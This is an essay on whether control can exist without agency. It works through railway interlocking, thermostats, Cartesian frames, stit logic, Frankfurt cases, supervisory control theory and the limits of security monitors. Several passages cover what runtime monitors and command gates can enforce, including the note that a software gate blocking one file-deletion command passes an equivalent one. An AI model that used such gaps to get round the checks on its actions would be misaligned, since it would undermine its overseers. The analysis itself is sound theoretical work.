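# Agency and sovereignty: can a system control action without being an agent?

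## Control, authority and agency: three things easily confused

Control is the power to settle whether an outcome happens, and agency is the capacity to act. A person steering a car has both, and we rarely need to distinguish them in daily life. The distinction matters for some machines and institutions, which settle what happens although it is doubtful that they act. They raise the question of whether control, even final control, can exist without an agent. Philosophers of action, political theorists, engineers and artificial intelligence researchers have each worked on parts of this question. One of the clearest cases is the railway interlocking, a machine dating from the mid-nineteenth century.

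An interlocking prevents a signaller from clearing the way for two trains whose paths conflict. In a mechanical signal box, some levers move the points, the rails that send a train onto one track or another, through rods, and others work the signals through wires. "Interlocking" originally meant the system in the lever frame that kept a lever from moving while another lever held a conflicting route (Connor, *London Underground Signalling*, 2022). Railways needed this once they had gathered the levers in one place, because the signaller could no longer see the points up close and could easily pull the wrong lever. Few of the possible ways to work the levers were useful, and many were dangerous (Calvert, *Principles of Interlocking*, 2004).

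### How the locking works

Each lever is either "normal", back in the frame, or "reversed", pulled forward. In the tappet locking that James Deakin of Stevens & Sons invented in 1870, each lever moves a flat blade with notched edges. Bars across the blades carry metal wedges, called tappets, that fit the notches. Suppose levers 1 and 2 clear the signals for two conflicting routes. While both are normal, the signaller can pull either one. When the signaller pulls lever 2, its blade slides and the side of the notch pushes the tappet out sideways, moving the bar until a tappet sits in the notch of blade 1 and stops that blade, and therefore lever 1, from moving.

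Engineers write this as 2R/1N, meaning that lever 2 reversed locks lever 1 normal. Swapping the two terms and exchanging N and R always gives a second valid relation, in this case 1R/2N.

Calvert uses the example of a small junction with four signals (levers 1 to 4) and one set of points (lever 5). Only one signal may clear at a time. Signals 1 and 3 require lever 5 normal, and signals 2 and 4 require it reversed. Five levers with two positions each have 32 combinations, but the locking allows only six. In two of these, all signals are at stop, with the points either normal or reversed. In the other four, one signal is clear and the points are set as it requires. The signaller can freely choose any of the six but cannot set the other 26, whether by mistake or on purpose, because no lever in the frame disables the locking.

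That finality has limits. Toucey and Buchanan's American machine, first used in 1875 at Spuyten Duyvil in New York, gave way if a signaller made a determined attempt to pull two levers at once. Better frames complete the locking before the lever has moved. Their locking is final for the person at the levers, but a fitter with tools and access to the machine can still take out a tappet and change the rule.

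When the signaller pulls hard on lever 1 and it doesn't move, we would naturally say that the frame stopped the signaller. It is hard to tell whether this describes something the frame did or only an obstruction, like a rusted hinge.

### A thermostat and a software gate

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches on the heating or cooling when the reading leaves the chosen range. It can raise or lower the temperature, and its switching affects its next reading. But an occupant can turn the dial or cut the power at any moment.

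The software gate stands between a program and the computer that would run its commands. When the program sends a command, such as one to delete a file, the gate checks it against a list of rules and either passes it on or blocks it. The gate never originates commands. If the program has no other route to the computer, a blocked command cannot run.

A thermostat can both bring about a warm room and prevent one, so it has full control, within the limits of its heater. The gate and the lever frame have only a veto, which is one-sided control. Each can prevent an outcome that it cannot produce. The lever frame, for example, can block a route, but it cannot set one unless someone pulls the levers.

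### What settles, what binds and who acts

"Who is in charge here?" can be a question about control, about authority or about agency, and the answers need not agree.

Control, as defined above, is about what an outcome depends on. A landslide that blocks the line stops the trains, but it has no authority because nobody has a duty to obey it.

Authority is a standing to make decisions that others treat as binding. According to Calvert, the inspecting officer Colonel Yolland refused in 1859 to approve the arrangements at Willesden Junction until the railway provided interlocking between points and signals. The engineer Austin Chambers, working with Stevens and Sons, then devised it. Yolland did not operate the levers himself, and his refusal had its effect because the people responsible for the junction took it as settling what they had to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*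 (2004) gives the example of a speed limit, which drivers are able to break but have a duty to obey. According to the entry, most theorists think that such a duty comes from the source of the directive and not from its content. A locked lever physically prevents the signaller from moving it but creates no such duty.

The entry also distinguishes *de facto* authority, which people generally accept, from authority that actually places duties on them. It explains the second kind as a normative power, an agent's ability to change what people owe or may do. On that account, an interlocking could not have that kind of authority unless it were an agent.

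An agent is a system that acts rather than merely causing things, but accounts differ on what acting requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that, in a very broad sense, anything that enters into causal relations acts on other things. In that sense, the frame acts on the lever just as rain acts on a roof. Philosophers usually mean something much narrower, the capacity for intentional action, which the dominant theory explains by mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Barandiaran and colleagues describe an intermediate notion, minimal agency, which they attribute to bacteria. A minimal agent is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal.

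Lawyers use "agent" in yet another sense, to mean someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal. In the definition that *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes, the agent also acts "subject to the principal's control". An estate agent is an agent in this sense because someone else directs the work. The philosophical question is whether a thing acts at all, regardless of whether it has a principal.

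Sovereignty, finally, is control over what a system does that no other part of the system can override. None of the three devices clearly has it. The thermostat has both sides of control, but the occupant can overrule it. The frame and the gate can't be overruled, but they have only a veto. In the signal box, neither the signaller nor the locking is sovereign over the routes, because only the signaller can set a route and only the locking can rule one out for good. The harder version of the problem is whether a single part could have control that is both two-sided and final without being an agent.

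In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives "sovereign" another meaning. He sorts possible advanced AI systems by how people would use them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and pursues broad, possibly very long-range objectives. The label describes how an AI operates in the world rather than a position within a system, and anything that pursues long-run objectives is already an agent on most accounts. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, notes that an AI doing an ordinary office job would qualify as a sovereign. If its manager overruled it every day, it would still be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense but would have no sovereignty in the sense just defined.

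### Three candidate answers

Many writers hold that a system can have control without being an agent. The philosopher Gentry argues in *Extended Control Systems* (2020) that artifacts such as thermostats, cruise control and camera autofocus can be controllers. Others deny that a thermostat is an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts it as a "delegated system" and not a delegated agent, because it uses its set temperature only for comparison with the current reading. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) appeals to the common intuition that a thermostat merely reacts and that nothing inside it evaluates alternatives. If thermostats are controllers but not agents, then control does not require agency. McFadzean's *Axionic Agency* project similarly distinguishes sovereignty, or final control, from agency.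 The lever frame seems to fit this distinction, since one can explain every locked lever by the shape of the notches without mentioning a purpose.

A critic will reply that the purpose has only moved to whoever cut those notches to keep trains from colliding. On this view, only agents have real control, and when a device seems to have it, an agent is exercising it through the device. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley treats having an aim as part of control and doubts that a heating and ventilation system qualifies, finding it unclear whether the system aims at anything and, if it does, whether the aim is its own or its builder's. Gentry's own example, in which the photographer controls the autofocus and the autofocus controls the lenses, can support the critic. The pseudonymous writer tsvibt (2022), in an essay on control in minds, calls this pattern transmission, as when a general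 gives orders to a commander who gives orders to privates.

On this view, it is hard to say whose control it is once the chain grows long. According to Calvert, one of the Great Western Railway's "double twist" frames, a type the company made between 1890 and 1906, still existed in the 1970s. Its designers can hardly have been directing anything by then. A defender can point to the railway that chose to keep such a frame in use, but then the controlling agent is a company, and whether companies are agents is disputed. Also, not every earlier contribution counts as control. In tsvibt's example, someone who makes a piece of code run faster does not thereby control what others use it for.

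The question of whether a system is an agent may also have no answer until we choose a criterion of agency. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend a strong form of this claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from four conditions, drawn largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it encounters. They argue that applying each condition first requires a choice that the system itself does not determine.

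The lever frame illustrates their point. If the system's boundary is drawn around the metalwork, the signaller is part of the environment, but if it is drawn around the whole signal box, the signaller's aims are inside the system. Whether something is the source of its action also depends on which causal variables are used to describe it, a limit that the inventors of one causal test acknowledge. Goals are too easy to attribute, since even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs counts as adaptive if any change of output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

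Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave the formal proof to later work. Their conclusion can also be read in more than one way. A verdict can depend on the choice of criterion without every criterion being equally good, and they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide the choice. If so, someone could accept that the verdict depends on the criterion and still hold that one criterion is best for a given purpose.

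### Why the question is more than verbal

People draw practical conclusions from describing a system as having control or as being an agent, so the dispute is about more than how to use the words "control" and "agent".

The most familiar issue is responsibility. Suppose a railway signalling frame clears two conflicting signals and trains collide. If a device's control is always indirectly some agent's control, an inquiry can trace responsibility to whoever designed, maintained or approved the locking. But if control can exist without an agent, something may have controlled the outcome even though no one is responsible for it. Gentry thinks an account of control shared between people and artifacts could help resolve such cases, but stays neutral on whether "control" carries any moral weight by itself.

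The descriptions also support different predictions about new circumstances. On many accounts, a system with a goal will look for another way when something blocks the usual one, whereas a mechanism repeats its motion. Railways fit points with a bolt that slides into a hole when the rails lie properly to one side or the other. In the simple form that Calvert describes, the bolt works the same way for both sides. If the connection to the points breaks, the bolt comes out and goes back into the same hole, although the points have not moved and the train will take the wrong track. A person on the spot who wanted the train to go the right way would look at the rails. Railways usually deal with the fault by adding another lock that the points themselves move, so that the signal cannot clear unless the points lie as expected.

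People who rely on a rule-enforcing system need to know that it enforces exactly the rules its makers built into it. Mechanical railway interlocking cannot be persuaded or bribed and does not get tired, as even a conscientious signaller might. But a software gate that blocks one command for deleting files will allow another command with the same effect unless someone has listed that one too.

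## What it is to control an outcome or an action

When engineers speak of control, they usually mean feedback. A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares the reading with a desired value called the set point, and uses the difference, called the error, to push the quantity back toward the set point. If a simple thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18, the error is two degrees and the heating comes on at full power. An error of five degrees would have the same effect, because the thermostat can only switch the heating on or off.

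The governor on James Watt's steam engine makes a finer correction. Christiaan Huygens invented the centrifugal governor in the seventeenth century for windmills and water wheels, and Watt adapted one to his engine in 1788. The engine turns a spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. Engineers call this proportional control because the correction grows with the error. An engine with a heavier load needs more steam, but the valve stays further open only while the balls hang lower, which requires the engine to turn more slowly. The engine therefore settles slightly below its old speed.

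Control must be defined by what a system can make happen or prevent. Feedback is only one method of control. A railway lever frame determines which signals can clear without measuring or correcting any error, whereas a governor with a jammed valve still responds to the engine's speed but controls nothing.

### Options, environments and outcomes

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives a definition of this kind. Garrabrant wanted a model of agency that does not begin with a fixed agent receiving inputs and sending outputs. A Cartesian frame has a set A of options, a set E of environments, and a function that gives a world, written a·e, for each option a and environment e. We can draw it as a matrix with options as rows, environments as columns and worlds as entries. An outcome is the set S of worlds in which it happens.

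Garrabrant defines three properties of an outcome:

- S is ensurable if some option a puts a·e in S for every environment e.
- S is preventable if some option a keeps a·e out of S for every environment e.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

The phrase "for every environment" makes this standard demanding, because an option that only usually works does not ensure the outcome. But the system doesn't need to know which environment it is in, since the option has to work in all of them.

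Take a gate across a railway siding, which can be open or shut, and a train that either tries to pass or does not.

| | Train tries to pass | Train does not try |
|---|---|---|
| Gate open | Train passes | No train passes, gate open |
| Gate shut | Train stops at the gate | No train passes, gate shut |

The train passes in only one of the four worlds. Shutting the gate rules that world out whatever the train does, so "the train passes" is preventable. But neither gate position guarantees it, because an open gate does not produce a train. The gate therefore has a veto over the train's passing but does not control it. It does control its own position, in Garrabrant's sense.

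If we swap the rows and columns, the train becomes the system and the gate its environment. The train can prevent its own passing by not trying, but it can't ensure that it passes, because the gate may be shut. So the gate and the train can each prevent this outcome, but neither controls it. Treated as a single system, the two can produce any of the four worlds, so together they control every outcome that is possible but not inevitable. In the same way, a signaller and a lever frame can jointly control a route that neither controls alone.

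A sensor would not give the gate control over the train's passing. It would add two rows to the matrix, "open only if a train tries" and "open only if no train tries", and neither makes a train come. But the gate could now control whether its position matches what the train does. A system observes a fact if it can make its choice of option depend on that fact. Garrabrant proves that a system cannot control a fact it observes, as long as there is at least one environment. A thermostat can both read and control the temperature because the temperature it reads now and the temperature it affects ten minutes later are different facts. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes the theorem as a hint that one could derive "before" and "after" from what a system can observe and control.

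What a system controls depends on which environments we consider. Garrabrant adds to one example an environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, and the agent then controls nothing. Suppose that a flood might wash away the whole siding. The gate can no longer ensure that it is shut, so it doesn't control even its own position. It keeps its veto, because no train passes in a flood. If the flood might instead remove the gate and leave the track usable, the gate loses its veto too. Garrabrant deals with such cases by letting us assume that certain environments will not occur. When we say that a thermostat controls a room's temperature, we assume that nobody has left the windows open in January. Anyone who claims that a system has final control likewise has to say which circumstances the claim covers.

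### Do options need a chooser?

These definitions may already assume an agent. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), which presents part of the theory to philosophers, takes as its basic building block an agent's ability to choose freely from a set of actions. It connects this with Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". A gate doesn't want anything, so it has no acts in this sense. If only free choosers have options, then we cannot use the matrix to show that a gate has a veto without being an agent.

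The mathematical definition of a Cartesian frame does not require an agent that chooses. A can be any set, and *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes its members as possible ways for the agent to be, explicitly not as actions. The definitions also work when we swap the agent and the environment. In Garrabrant's example of a person who may carry an umbrella in rain or sun, the swap makes rain and sun the weather's "options", although the weather does not choose between them.

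It is harder to explain where the rows come from. A real lock follows one rule, so physics determines what it does when a train approaches. The other rows describe either other positions of the metal or other rules that a builder could have given the lock. A critic who thinks that all control is some agent's control will say that the options belonged to the builder.

Suppose we accept this and give the lock just one row, "shut whenever a train tries to pass". The lock now controls nothing, because one row cannot lie both wholly inside an outcome and wholly outside it. It still has a veto, because no train passes anywhere in that row. A veto in this formal sense needs no alternatives, so a brick wall across the track has a veto too. Two-sided control needs at least two options, so it always raises the question of what selects between them, which makes it the harder test for the idea of control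 without an agent.

Whether the thermostat controls the temperature depends on how we describe it. If its options are "heating on" and "heating off", it has two rows and can raise the temperature or let it fall. If we describe it by its whole policy, to heat below 20 degrees and stop above, it has one row, so it guarantees a warm room but does not control whether the room is warm. Garrabrant's theory permits both descriptions, which gives some support to the claim by Abel, Barreto and colleagues that whether something counts as an agent depends on a prior choice of frame.

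### Seeing to it that

Some logicians would object to separating the gate's power from agency. The logic of "seeing to it that", or stit, grew out of articles by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, who published a book on it in 2001. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) calls it one of the most prominent accounts of agency in the philosophy of action. In this logic, several futures are open at any moment, and each agent's choice narrows them down. An agent sees to it that something is the case if it holds in every future the agent's choice leaves open.

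That basic version is very broad, because whatever is bound to happen also holds in all those futures. By that test, everyone sees to it that two and two make four. Under the "deliberative" version, agent i sees to it that φ when i's choice guarantees φ and φ was not already settled. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) writes this as [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ.

The shut gate meets this test. No train passes in either column of its row, and the outcome was not already settled, because an open gate would have let a train through. The brick wall fails the test because it has only one row, so the outcome was settled from the start. This fits the ordinary sense that a shut gate does something that a wall doesn't. If agency consists in guaranteeing an unsettled outcome, then the gate is an agent whenever it exercises its veto, and no system can control an outcome in this way without being an agent.

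The logic also requires that agents' choices be independent, so that any choice by one agent can be combined with any choice by another. The matrix therefore has a column for a train that *tries* to pass. "Passes" could not be a choice, because a train cannot pass a shut gate. Similarly, in the signal box, pulling on a locked lever has to count as the signaller's choice and moving it as the result, because the lock stops the lever from moving but doesn't stop the signaller from pulling it.

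This may not be enough to make the gate an agent. A stit formula starts with a list of agents and describes what their choices guarantee, but it doesn't test whether something on the list is an agent. If we list the weather, then the weather sees to it that the ground is wet. A stit theorist can answer that the weather can turn out in different ways but has no choices. But then choice is what makes something an agent, and the logic assumes choice without explaining it. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) separates causal ability, the possibility that an agent sees to something, from epistemic ability, which on Broersen's proposal is the possibility that the agent *knows* it is seeing to it. A gate could have causal ability, which is close to Garrabrant's ensurability, but it is hard to see how it could have epistemic ability.

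### The intervener who never intervenes

Controlling what a person does is different from controlling whether a train passes, because the person is also doing something. The best-known test case comes from Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will step in only if Jones is going to decide on something else. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible even though he had no alternative, because Black's readiness to step in played no role in leading him to act.

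In a footnote, Frankfurt lets the reader replace Black with a machine programmed to do the same thing, or even with natural forces "involving no will or design at all". Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, describes such a machine. In his version, Black is a neurosurgeon who has secretly put a mechanism in Jones's brain, and a computer monitors Jones through it. If Jones inclines towards voting for Carter, the computer makes him decide to vote for Reagan and do so. If Jones decides on Reagan by himself, the computer keeps monitoring but does not intervene.

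Suppose the device can be armed or off, and Jones may be inclined to vote for either candidate. In Garrabrant's terms, arming the device ensures a vote for Reagan, but neither setting prevents one, because Jones may vote for Reagan anyway when the device is off. This is the reverse of the gate, which can prevent an outcome but not ensure it. Black could do both if he could also program the device to produce a vote for Carter. If we replace him with natural forces that can only push towards Reagan, the result is inevitable but nothing controls it.

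It is also doubtful that the device controls Jones's *action*. While it is idle, Jones acts without its influence. If it took over his brain, Fischer thinks, it is not clear that Jones would be acting at all. In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci uses this doubt to argue against Frankfurt. In his version of the case, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. If Black takes over, Jones is only an instrument, like a baton in a policeman's hand. Jones then does not kill Smith, so Frankfurt has not shown that Jones couldn't avoid killing him. By the same argument, the device in the voting example guarantees that a ballot is cast for Reagan, but not that Jones votes for him.

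Di Nucci considers the reply that an intervention could be brief. Black might grab the steering wheel just long enough to put the car on the right exit, after which Jones drives on. Di Nucci answers that Jones was heading elsewhere and will turn back, so Black must keep correcting him, which amounts to taking over. This answer is convincing if Jones never changes his mind. But Frankfurt lists a terrible threat among Black's methods, and a person who gives in to a threat still acts, even if unfreely. A machine could also deliver such a threat. So a device can control whether someone performs an action, as long as it works through the person's own decision rather than replacing it.

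Others object that Jones did have an alternative. The device needs a sign that he is about to decide otherwise, and the "flicker of freedom" response, described in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, is that he could have given or withheld that sign. In Peter van Inwagen's version, which Fischer discusses, Jones could have prevented the state of affairs in which he votes for Reagan *on his own*. The matrix gives the same result, since Jones can both ensure and prevent that state of affairs. But Frankfurt suggested that the sign might be a twitch of the face, which Jones need not produce deliberately. Fischer replies to van Inwagen that control, in the sense that matters for responsibility, would require an alternative in which Jones does something else as a result of his own practical reasoning, and the device rules that out. If Fischer is right, Garrabrant's definition is too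 broad for this purpose, because it can count a twitch as an option.

### The driver who does nothing

Frankfurt's later paper *The Problem of Action* (1978) seems to give idleness more weight. In its example, a driver coasts downhill, content with the car's speed and direction, and never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver was ready and able to intervene.

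Frankfurt builds this on a notion of purposive movement that is very close to feedback control. A movement is purposive when some mechanism would compensate for anything that disturbed it, so the widening of a person's pupils as the light fades is purposive. As Carter explains in summarising the paper, this widening is not an action because the person does not guide it. Frankfurt's account therefore allows something other than an agent to control a movement, even inside a human body, but counts the movement as an action only if the agent guides it.

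If an idle driver controls a car, an idle device might seem to control Jones's vote. Di Nucci notes that, on the 1978 view, Black takes part even when he does nothing, because he can still correct Jones. This seems to conflict with the 1969 paper, where Black's presence makes no difference. We can reconcile the two papers by reading them as answers to different questions. Black's readiness helps to determine what could have happened instead, but it does not help to explain why Jones voted as he did. Likewise, the driver's readiness does not help to explain the car's speed, which is due to gravity.

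*Agentially Controlled Action* argues that being ready to intervene in a movement is not enough for an agent to control it. In its main example, breathing, a centre in the brainstem uses feedback from receptors that track the gases in the blood to adjust the depth and rhythm of each breath. A person can take over at any moment, for instance to show impatience or to pause in a speech. If readiness to intervene were sufficient, every ordinary breath would be an action, and intuitively it is not. The paper concludes that agents control a movement only when they actually intervene in it, typically through many small adjustments.

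This counts heavily against readiness as a test of *action*, but less against readiness as a kind of power. Someone who can hold their breath has some power over whether the next breath comes, even while the brainstem does the breathing. Similarly, an armed device has power over the result of the vote even while Jones votes.

### Guiding and regulating

In a 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza illustrate the difference between two kinds of control with a dual-control car. A learner steers to the right. The instructor is content with this, but would have used the second set of controls to force the car to the right if the learner had begun to steer anywhere else. The learner has *guidance control*, because the car turns as it does through the learner's own steering, but lacks *regulative control*, the power to make the car go another way. In 1982, Fischer had used "control" to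 mean the freedom to do otherwise, which is the regulative kind.

Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires only guidance control, which means that the action comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and that responds to reasons. Taylor (2010) argues against their account in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*. The distinction between guidance and regulative control is useful here whether or not they are right about responsibility. Garrabrant's matrix roughly captures regulative control. It does not capture guidance control, because it lists what would result from each option but not how the actual result comes about.

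We can now replace the instructor with a device. If the device can only force right turns, it has neither kind of control while the learner steers right, because it does not guide the turn and could not have sent the car left. But suppose it also has a setting that forces left turns, and a timer switches it between the two. It can now send the car either way, whatever the learner tries, but it may never move the wheel, because the learner may happen to steer the way it is set. On this description, the device has regulative control over the car's direction without performing any of the turns. A critic will say that the control belongs to whoever set the timer. The defender can answer that this person may be long gone, and that the car's direction now depends on the timer.

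## How a mechanism enforces rules, and which rules it can enforce

A lever frame and a software gate never start anything, but each can make a whole system follow a rule. Control engineers have a mathematical theory of which rules such mechanisms can enforce, called supervisory control. It began with Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). The theory divides a system into a plant, such as a factory, communication network or railway, which produces events, and a supervisor, which can prevent some of them.

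### Disabling events without choosing them

An event is an abrupt change, such as a machine breaking down or a train entering a stretch of track. The basic theory includes only the order of events, not the time between them, so each run of the plant is a string of events. Σ is the set of all events, and L is the set of strings that the plant can physically produce.

Engineers call an event controllable if the supervisor can disable it at any time. The other events form the set Σu of uncontrollable events. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), give machine breakdowns and lost network packets as examples. After each string of events that the plant can produce, the supervisor specifies which events may come next, and this set must include all the uncontrollable ones. The plant then produces one of the permitted events or none, so the supervisor cannot force an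 event to happen, even by disabling every other event.

Ramadge and Wonham call the supervisor "the agent doing the controlling", but in their mathematics it is only a function from strings of past events to sets of permitted events. An engineer can also build it as a second machine that runs beside the plant, so that an event occurs only if both machines have a transition for it. The second machine prevents an event by having no transition for it, so it enforces the rule without containing a statement of the rule.

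### Two trains and one stretch of track

Suppose trains 1 and 2 run on separate loops that share one stretch of track. Each train repeatedly enters and leaves the stretch, which gives four events: enter1, leave1, enter2 and leave2. The rule is that the two trains must never be in the stretch at the same time. A signal guards each entrance, so the supervisor can disable enter1 and enter2. The supervisor can't keep a train from leaving, so leave1 and leave2 are uncontrollable.

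Without a supervisor, the plant has four states, one of which has both trains inside. The supervisor needs only three:

| State | Supervisor disables | Possible next events |
|---|---|---|
| Track empty | Nothing | enter1 or enter2 |
| Train 1 inside | enter2 | leave1, which empties the track |
| Train 2 inside | enter1 | leave2, which empties the track |

The plant can reach the forbidden state only if enter2 occurs while train 1 is inside or enter1 occurs while train 2 is inside. The supervisor disables each event exactly when the other train is inside. When the track is empty, it leaves both signals clear, and the first train to arrive goes in.

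To say when this works in general, let K be the set of strings that we want to allow, and K̄ the set of all beginnings of strings in K. Ramadge and Wonham call K controllable if

K̄Σu ∩ L ⊆ K̄

The left-hand side is the set of all sequences that the plant can produce and that consist of an allowed beginning followed by one uncontrollable event. The condition requires each of these sequences to be an allowed beginning too, so that an event the supervisor cannot stop never turns an allowed run into a forbidden one. If K is not empty and contains every beginning of its own sequences, a supervisor that produces exactly K exists if and only if K is controllable.

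The two trains meet the condition. After enter1, the only possible uncontrollable event is leave1, which the rule allows. The same holds for train 2. When the track is empty, neither train can leave.

Suppose train 2 has poor brakes and may overrun its signal, which makes enter2 uncontrollable. The string "enter1" is allowed, and the plant can follow it with enter2, but "enter1, enter2" puts both trains inside. The condition fails, and no change to the supervisor can fix it, because the problem is in the plant.

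The supervisor can still enforce something stricter. Ramadge and Wonham prove that every K contains a largest controllable part, which keeps all the restrictions of K and adds as few as possible. Here that part consists of the strings in which train 1 never enters. Train 2 might come at any moment, so the supervisor must hold train 1 at its signal permanently. If train 1 can overrun its signal too, the largest controllable part is empty and no supervisor can enforce the rule. The railway would then have to change the plant, for example by moving the signals back so that an overrunning train stops short of the shared track.

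Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and serves only one of the animals, and one of the cat's doors cannot shut. The supervisor must keep the animals from meeting and always leave them a way back to their starting rooms, but otherwise give them as much freedom as it can. The calculation starts with all 25 combinations of positions and removes those where the animals meet or cannot get back. It then removes any from which the cat could use the door that won't shut to reach a combination already removed. The resulting supervisor has only two states. When the cat leaves its starting room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in. When the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse visit only rooms from which it can return.

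The main practical obstacle is the number of joint states. Ten trains with two states each have 1,024 joint states, and each additional train doubles that number.

### Keeping the rule by letting nothing happen

A supervisor can obey the rule by holding both trains at their signals forever. To exclude such solutions, the theory marks some strings as completed tasks. A supervised plant is nonblocking if every string it can produce can be extended to a completed task.

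Suppose the task is complete once each train has been through at least once and the track is empty. The three-state supervisor is then nonblocking. Holding train 1 forever, with or without train 2, blocks the plant. So if train 2 can overrun its signal, no supervisor can both enforce the rule and leave it possible for both trains to get through.

Supervisors that work well separately can block the plant when combined. Suppose one supervisor makes train 1 go first and another makes train 2 go first. Either supervisor alone would let both trains through. If both operate at once, neither train can move, because every event needs permission from both supervisors. Ramadge and Wonham show that two nonblocking supervisors remain nonblocking together only if every partial sequence of events that both allow can be extended to a completed task that both allow. So when several parts of a system each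 have a veto, checking each part separately does not show that the whole system can complete its tasks.

Even a nonblocking supervisor guarantees little. The three-state supervisor allows train 1 to circle its loop forever while train 2 waits at its signal. Train 2 *could* enter whenever the track is empty, but nothing in the system makes it do so.

### What a monitor can guarantee by halting a program

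A closely related theory in computer security concerns monitors that check each step of a running program and stop the program when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and many operating system checks work this way. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), found that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens.

The monitor has information only about the current run, so it can enforce only policies that each run keeps or breaks by itself. A ban on leaking a secret is not such a policy, because whether a program leaks depends partly on what it would have output if the secret had been different. The monitor also has no information about the future. It cannot allow a violation that the program might correct later, because the program might end first. Finally, it has to reject, after a finite number of steps, any run that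 breaks the policy.

Together, these requirements give the formal definition. A set of runs P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ, and τ is any continuation.

"Never both trains inside" is a safety property. Any run that breaks the rule does so at a definite moment, when the second train enters, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. "Every train eventually gets through" is what computer scientists call a liveness property, which means that any finite run could still be continued in a way that satisfies it. However long train 2 has waited, it may still get through later, so no finite run is enough to establish that the rule has been broken. A monitor that can only halt the trains cannot enforce this rule, since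 halting them ensures that train 2 never gets through.

In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can ensure that a seller who has taken a customer's money does nothing except provide the service, but it can't ensure that the customer gets the service, because the seller may stop acting.

There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. "No train waits more than ten minutes" is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment. Stopping the trains cannot prevent a violation, though, since time keeps passing while they wait. Schneider makes this point about programs that wait for a shared resource. A monitor can enforce a limit counted in program steps, since a halted program takes no more steps, but not a limit counted in seconds.

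Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into an exact test. They separate the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. In their example, a monitor can forbid logins for three time units after a failure, because it can count the ticks and block any login that comes too soon. It cannot guarantee that every request leads to a delivery within three time units, because there the violation arrives with a tick. They prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when it meets three conditions:

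- Every violation has already become irreparable at some action that the monitor could have prevented.
- A computer can always work out whether a finite run is still acceptable.
- A run in which nothing has happened yet is acceptable.

The distinction between actions a monitor can prevent and actions it can only observe is close to Ramadge and Wonham's, and it leads to the same conclusion about the train with poor brakes. If the monitor can only observe enter2, it cannot prevent the event that violates the policy. But the two theories treat precaution differently. Basin and colleagues require a monitor to be transparent, which means it may not stop a run that complies with the policy. Holding train 1 back forever would break that requirement, although the largest controllable part requires it. An engineer can avoid the conflict by making the stricter rule the policy, but then has to justify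 that rule to the people it affects.

### Monitors that hold actions back and insert others

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change what a program does instead of just halting it. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied "edit automata", which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one of their own. An edit automaton can hold back a program's actions while letting the program continue as if they had succeeded. Once the held actions form an acceptable sequence, the automaton releases them in order.

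Such a monitor can enforce the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The rule is a liveness property, because an audit may always come later. The monitor holds back all of the program's actions until the program performs the audit. If the audit never comes, none of the actions takes effect, and a run with no actions satisfies the rule. Databases use a similar technique for transactions, so that a transfer between two accounts takes effect completely or not at all.

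Ligatti and colleagues show that edit automata can enforce a class of rules they call renewal properties, provided that a computer can check whether a finite run is acceptable and that the empty run is acceptable. Under a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it has infinitely many acceptable stopping points. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties.

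This method cannot enforce the rule "every train eventually gets through". Suppose a new train always arrives before the previous one has gone through. Every train gets through, but after the first arrival at least one train is always waiting, so the run has no further acceptable stopping points. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same pattern in programs that open and close resources, and it means that this method cannot enforce availability in general.

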